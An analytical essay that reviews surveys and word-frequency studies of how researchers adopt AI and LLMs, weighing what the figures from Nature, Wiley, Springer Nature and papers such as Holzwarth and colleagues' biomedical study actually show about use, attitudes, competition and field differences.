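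In a 2023 *Nature* poll of some 1,600 researchers, more than half expected AI tools to become "very important" or "essential" in their field within a decade, though they also had strong concerns, according to the news digest Library Learning Space (2023). In May 2025 *Nature* reported on a survey of about 5,000 researchers, who were sharply divided over when it is acceptable to use AI and what authors should disclose (Library Learning Space, 2025). They generally accepted using chatbots to help prepare manuscripts, but relatively few had done so, and those who had often did not disclose it.

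In 2025, respondents approved of a use of AI that few of them had taken up, while in 2026 many used AI in a way that most respondents thought too risky. The questions were about different tasks and different people may have answered them, so the results do not show that opinion turned against AI within a year.

### Wiley's surveys

Wiley's surveys come closer to measuring change. *Wiley Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications in New Study* describes two surveys from 2024, one with 1,043 responses in the spring and one with 4,946 in late summer. Between them, Wiley interviewed 18 researchers to refine a list of 43 possible uses of AI in research. It surveyed another 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and announced the changes in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025).

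| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI tools | 57% | 84% |
| Used AI for research and publication tasks | 45% | 62% |
| Worried about inaccuracies and hallucinations | 51% | 64% |
| Worried about privacy and security | 47% | 58% |
| Share of possible uses in which AI already outperforms people, in respondents' opinion | over half | 30% |

Of the 2025 respondents, 85 per cent said that AI had made them more efficient, and nearly three quarters said it had improved both the quantity and the quality of their work. Futurism (2025) was therefore only partly right to describe the results as growing mistrust of what the technology can do. People who rely on a tool also have more reason to worry about its mistakes than people who don't use it. The worry extended beyond invented content, since eWeek lists the 2024 figure simply as concern about accuracy.

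The fall from over half to 30 per cent is in the share of uses, not of people. Wiley's wording in 2024 suggests that it counted a use whenever most respondents thought AI did it better. If so, small shifts in opinion could produce a large fall. If 52 per cent of respondents favoured AI on each of ten uses in one year and 48 per cent in the next, the count would drop from ten to none, although only four people in a hundred had changed their minds. Apple's all-or-nothing scoring of puzzles had the same weakness. Wiley does not say in the announcement whether respondents in 2025 judged the same 43 uses.

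The samples differed too, but a change in the respondents' countries cannot explain all the growth. In 2024, 59 per cent of Wiley's respondents in China and 57 per cent in Germany used AI for research, against 44 per cent elsewhere. Even if every respondent in 2025 had been in China, the 2024 rates would have given a total of only 59 per cent, not 62. The 2025 respondents may still have been keener on AI, whatever their country. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, from Elsevier, another large publisher, reports a similar increase. The share who had used AI tools for work rose from 37 to 58 per cent in a year. Use almost certainly rose, though neither company's figures show exactly how much. Both companies have a commercial interest in AI. Wiley, for instance, supplies content to AI developers, and its announcement recommends "purpose-built tools" for researchers.

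### Estimating use from the words in papers

Surveys depend on people admitting what they do, but researchers can estimate LLM use from published papers without determining whether any particular author used one. LLMs favour certain words, such as "underscore" and "delve". If those words suddenly become more common across thousands of papers after the release of ChatGPT, many of the authors must have had help from an LLM.

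Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak made the most detailed estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), a study of 1.2 million biomedical papers. They used 379 marker words from their group's earlier paper, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025 to estimate how often authors would have used the word without LLMs. By this estimate, "these" would have appeared in 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50 per cent.

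The 17-point difference understates LLM use, because many abstracts that an LLM edited would have contained "these" anyway. By the old trend, 67 per cent of abstracts should have lacked the word, but only 50 per cent did. LLMs must therefore have altered at least 17 of every 67 abstracts that would have lacked it, or about a quarter. In general, if *p* is the expected share of texts with the word and *q* is the observed share, the share that an LLM has edited is at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

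A large set of words gives a higher and more accurate estimate of LLM use than a single word, because an LLM rarely avoids all of them. In 2022, 17 per cent of full papers contained none of a set of 251 marker words. The trend implies about 16 per cent for 2025, but the actual figure was 5 per cent. By the formula, 68 per cent of the papers that should have been free of these words were not. With a set chosen to give the highest reliable estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues arrive at 77 per cent of papers for 2025 and 89 per cent for December alone.

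At this level, small errors in the expected figure change the estimate substantially. If scientists had picked up the marker words from reading AI-generated prose, so that only 10 per cent of unaided papers lacked all 251 words instead of 16 per cent, the estimate would fall from 68 to 50 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened, and that people may also now avoid words like "delve", but they think both effects are small compared with direct editing. They also tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation assumed that human vocabulary had stayed the same, so it could not detect errors caused by a change in it.

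One paragraph polished by an LLM is enough to put a paper among the 89 per cent with signs of LLM help, so that figure does not measure how much of the text LLMs wrote. Holzwarth and colleagues found such signs in 68 per cent of 255-word passages from discussion sections and 32 per cent of those from methods sections.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated something narrower, the share of sentences that an LLM has substantially changed. They counted words in papers from before ChatGPT and in LLM-generated text, then found the mixture of the two that best matched later papers. Light proofreading raises the estimate by only about one percentage point. The method's weakness is that the result depends on the model and prompt used to generate the comparison text. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this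 kind estimated 18 and 35 per cent for much the same computer science abstracts from early 2024.

Other papers, including *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) and *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), apply these methods to particular fields and languages.

| Texts | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
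| Computer science preprints, abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| Mathematics preprints, abstracts | September 2024 | 7.7% of sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| *Nature* and its sister journals, abstracts | September 2024 | 8.9% of sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| Civil and environmental engineering, abstracts | 2025 | 26.9% of abstracts | *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* |
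| Biomedicine, abstracts | 2025 | 53% of abstracts | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Journal abstracts in Korean | 2025 | 41.9% of abstracts | *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* |
| Journal abstracts in Korean | 2026 | 72.1% of abstracts | *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* |

The gap between engineering and biomedicine is partly due to different methods. The engineering study used the simple difference in frequency, which gave 14 per cent for biomedical abstracts in 2024, while the newer formula gives 31 per cent.

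In *Nature*'s 2025 poll, 28 per cent of respondents had used AI to edit a paper and 8 per cent to write a first draft, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLMs in 52 per cent of biomedical papers from 2024. They suspect that people under-report their use. But a paper usually has several authors, and only one of them needs to have used an LLM for signs of it to appear. If two people write a paper and each has a 28 per cent chance of editing it with AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.72², or 48 per cent. This overstates the effect, because not everyone who has tried AI editing uses it on every paper, but the two figures can still be compatible without much dishonesty.

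### More LLM wording, much the same science

Widespread use of LLMs has not yet changed much about papers besides their wording. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health and the life sciences. Of 14,484 common English words, 796 surged after 2022 and 199, including "good" and "happen", declined. "Delve" and 70 others rose and then fell. Most other trends continued as before, including a years-long shift towards more technical terms and a more standard structure.

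Some results that looked like effects of LLMs had other causes. Topics in the health and life sciences seemed to become less varied after 2022, which would fit the fear that researchers are all asking the same chatbot for ideas. Most of this apparent decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about licences, data and authors' contributions, which more and more journals print in every article.

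This is good evidence against claims that LLMs had transformed or ruined science by 2025. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the work, since counting words and sections cannot show whether a result is correct. The data also end before the mathematical results of 2026.

### Fields, careers and languages

Computer scientists have taken up LLMs fastest and mathematicians most slowly, judging by how often words typical of LLM output appear in their papers. Mathematicians may still use AI, since a proof that an agent found and a person wrote up, mostly in symbols, would contain few of these words. Among Wiley's respondents in 2024, fields differed more in their attitudes to AI than in their use of it. Life scientists were the least likely to want to be early adopters, at 27 per cent against 44 per cent of computer scientists, but they had used AI for research or writing about as often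 as others.

Less experienced researchers use the tools more. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, received 10,480 responses to a survey in March 2026. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports that about 48 per cent of respondents with less than three years' experience frequently used AI to gather information and edit papers, compared with 34 per cent of those with twenty years or more.

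The largest differences concern language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37 per cent of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 showed signs of LLM use, against 72 per cent from elsewhere. The figures ranged from 28 per cent for Britain to 85 per cent for South Korea. Help with English clearly explains much of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because the Korean study found the same shift in abstracts written in Korean, about a year after it appeared in the English abstracts of the same articles.

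### Does experience lower expectations?

Wiley interprets its results as a "reality check", in which researchers tried AI, found its limits and lowered their expectations. If this is right, people should rate AI lower after using it than before, and experienced users should rate it lower than otherwise similar beginners.

The changes between 2024 and 2025 fit this account. They are more striking because the models improved over the same year, so researchers must have raised their standards or previously thought too highly of the models. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), based on interviews with eight computer scientists about the public rankings of LLMs, also supports this account. Nearly all expressed "pragmatic skepticism", which came more from personal experience and colleagues than from the rankings. Eight people are too few to show how common this skepticism is.

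But Wiley did not question the same people twice. Enthusiasts probably tried AI first and more doubtful colleagues later, which would lower users' average opinion even if nobody had changed their mind. Wiley's figures for company researchers also count against a simple version of the account. Company researchers were more likely to have AI tools provided by their employers (58 per cent, against 40 per cent overall), and they thought AI better than people in half of the possible uses, against 30 per cent for all respondents. Either they had better tools or training, or they were more favourable to begin with.

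Experience can also raise expectations, as it did for the computational biologist who had Claude translate his student's unfinished program. IOP Publishing (2025), a publisher of physics journals, found that the share of respondents who expected generative AI to have a positive effect on peer review rose from 29 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025. It warned that the second sample was much smaller and came from a different population. The same caution applies to the fall that Wiley reported.

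### Does competition force people to use it?

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology, told *Nature* that researchers who want "to stay in the fight" have no choice but to use some of these tools. If he is right, researchers are likely to use AI even when they think it is bad for science, and to see more benefit to their own work than to their field. Use is also likely to be highest where careers depend most on output.

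Researchers can sensibly use LLMs and still wish that nobody had them. Suppose a committee shortlists the ten candidates with the most papers out of a hundred. A candidate who uses an LLM to write a third more papers moves up the list if the others don't use one. If all hundred do the same, the shortlist stays the same and reviewers have a third more papers to read.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found an advantage of about this size. They studied 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024, comparing researchers' output before and after their first abstract that looked LLM-assisted with that of similar researchers who had not adopted the tools. Adopters posted 36 per cent more papers on a site for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent more in biology and 60 per cent more in the social sciences. Polished prose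 also became a worse guide to quality. Papers in more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted.

Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that LLMs caused the extra papers. A researcher who writes a lot has more chances to produce an abstract that the detector flags, and people may adopt LLMs when they are already busy with several projects. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, reports a much larger gap. In a study of 41 million papers, scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. That study covers AI in general, including older kinds of machine learning, and successful laboratories may have been the first to afford it.

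The best evidence for this explanation is that nearly 60 per cent of *Nature*'s respondents reported a fear of falling behind. The Microbiology Society (2026) found that 73 per cent of its respondents expected AI to benefit their own research, while only 23 per cent of *Nature*'s respondents thought it was currently benefiting science. One would expect this pattern from competition, but the two groups answered different questions, and the Microbiology Society's was about the future.

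The evidence from papers is weaker. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), which contains the same study of word frequencies, reports that LLMs had altered 22.9 per cent of sentences in abstracts by computer scientists who posted at least three papers a year, and 20.0 per cent in abstracts by those who posted fewer. The share was also higher in abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, at 23.0 per cent against 18.7 per cent in less similar ones. This could mean that researchers in crowded fields were racing to publish, but Liang also found some evidence that LLMs make papers more alike, which would produce the same pattern without any race.

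Young researchers may use AI more because they are competing for jobs, or just because they are more at ease with new software. Anthropic's survey of social scientists doesn't settle which explanation is right either. Pollsters could separate the two by asking users whether they would support a limit on AI that applied to everyone, since people who use it only to keep up should say yes.

### Do people object only to general chatbots?

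Another possibility is that scientists distrust chatbots but welcome models built for one scientific job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Peter Coles, for example, signed the Dutch letter but considers machine learning essential in cosmology. If many scientists think as he does, they should rate specialised tools above chatbots and choose them when they can.

*Nature*'s respondents seem more hostile to LLM tools than to AI as a whole, since 63 per cent thought the risks of using such tools on data and literature were too great, while 48 per cent felt negative about AI. However, the first question asked people to weigh risks against benefits and the second asked how they felt, so the 15-point gap may come from the wording.

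In practice, however, researchers mostly use general tools. In Wiley's 2025 survey, 80 per cent used general tools such as ChatGPT and 25 per cent used AI research assistants. In Springer Nature's survey, general-purpose models made up 75.9 per cent of the tools respondents mentioned. They may not have had much choice, because on average only 11 per cent of Wiley's respondents had heard of the specialised tools it asked about, and only 11 per cent of Springer Nature's had institutional funding for their main AI tool. The preference for specialised models is therefore plausible but untested. The surveys also mostly cover assistants for reading and writing, which are often built on the same LLMs as the chatbots, so they provide little evidence of how scientists regard protein models.

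The task may matter more than the kind of model. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed the answers of 3,785 doctoral students in science, engineering and medicine who chose to take part in *Nature*'s 2025 graduate survey. The students rated how comfortable they were with using AI to write an article, collect and analyse data, design experiments, and follow and summarise the literature. Many were comfortable with some tasks but not others, so they did not divide simply into supporters and opponents. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), nearly three quarters of 457 researchers used generative AI for research, mostly for writing, summarising and programming, and far fewer for designing studies or collecting data.

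A researcher who uses a chatbot to correct her English but would never let it choose her experiment can truthfully call herself both a user and a sceptic when asked separate questions. If a poll asks only whether she feels positive or negative about AI, she has to decide which of these to report.
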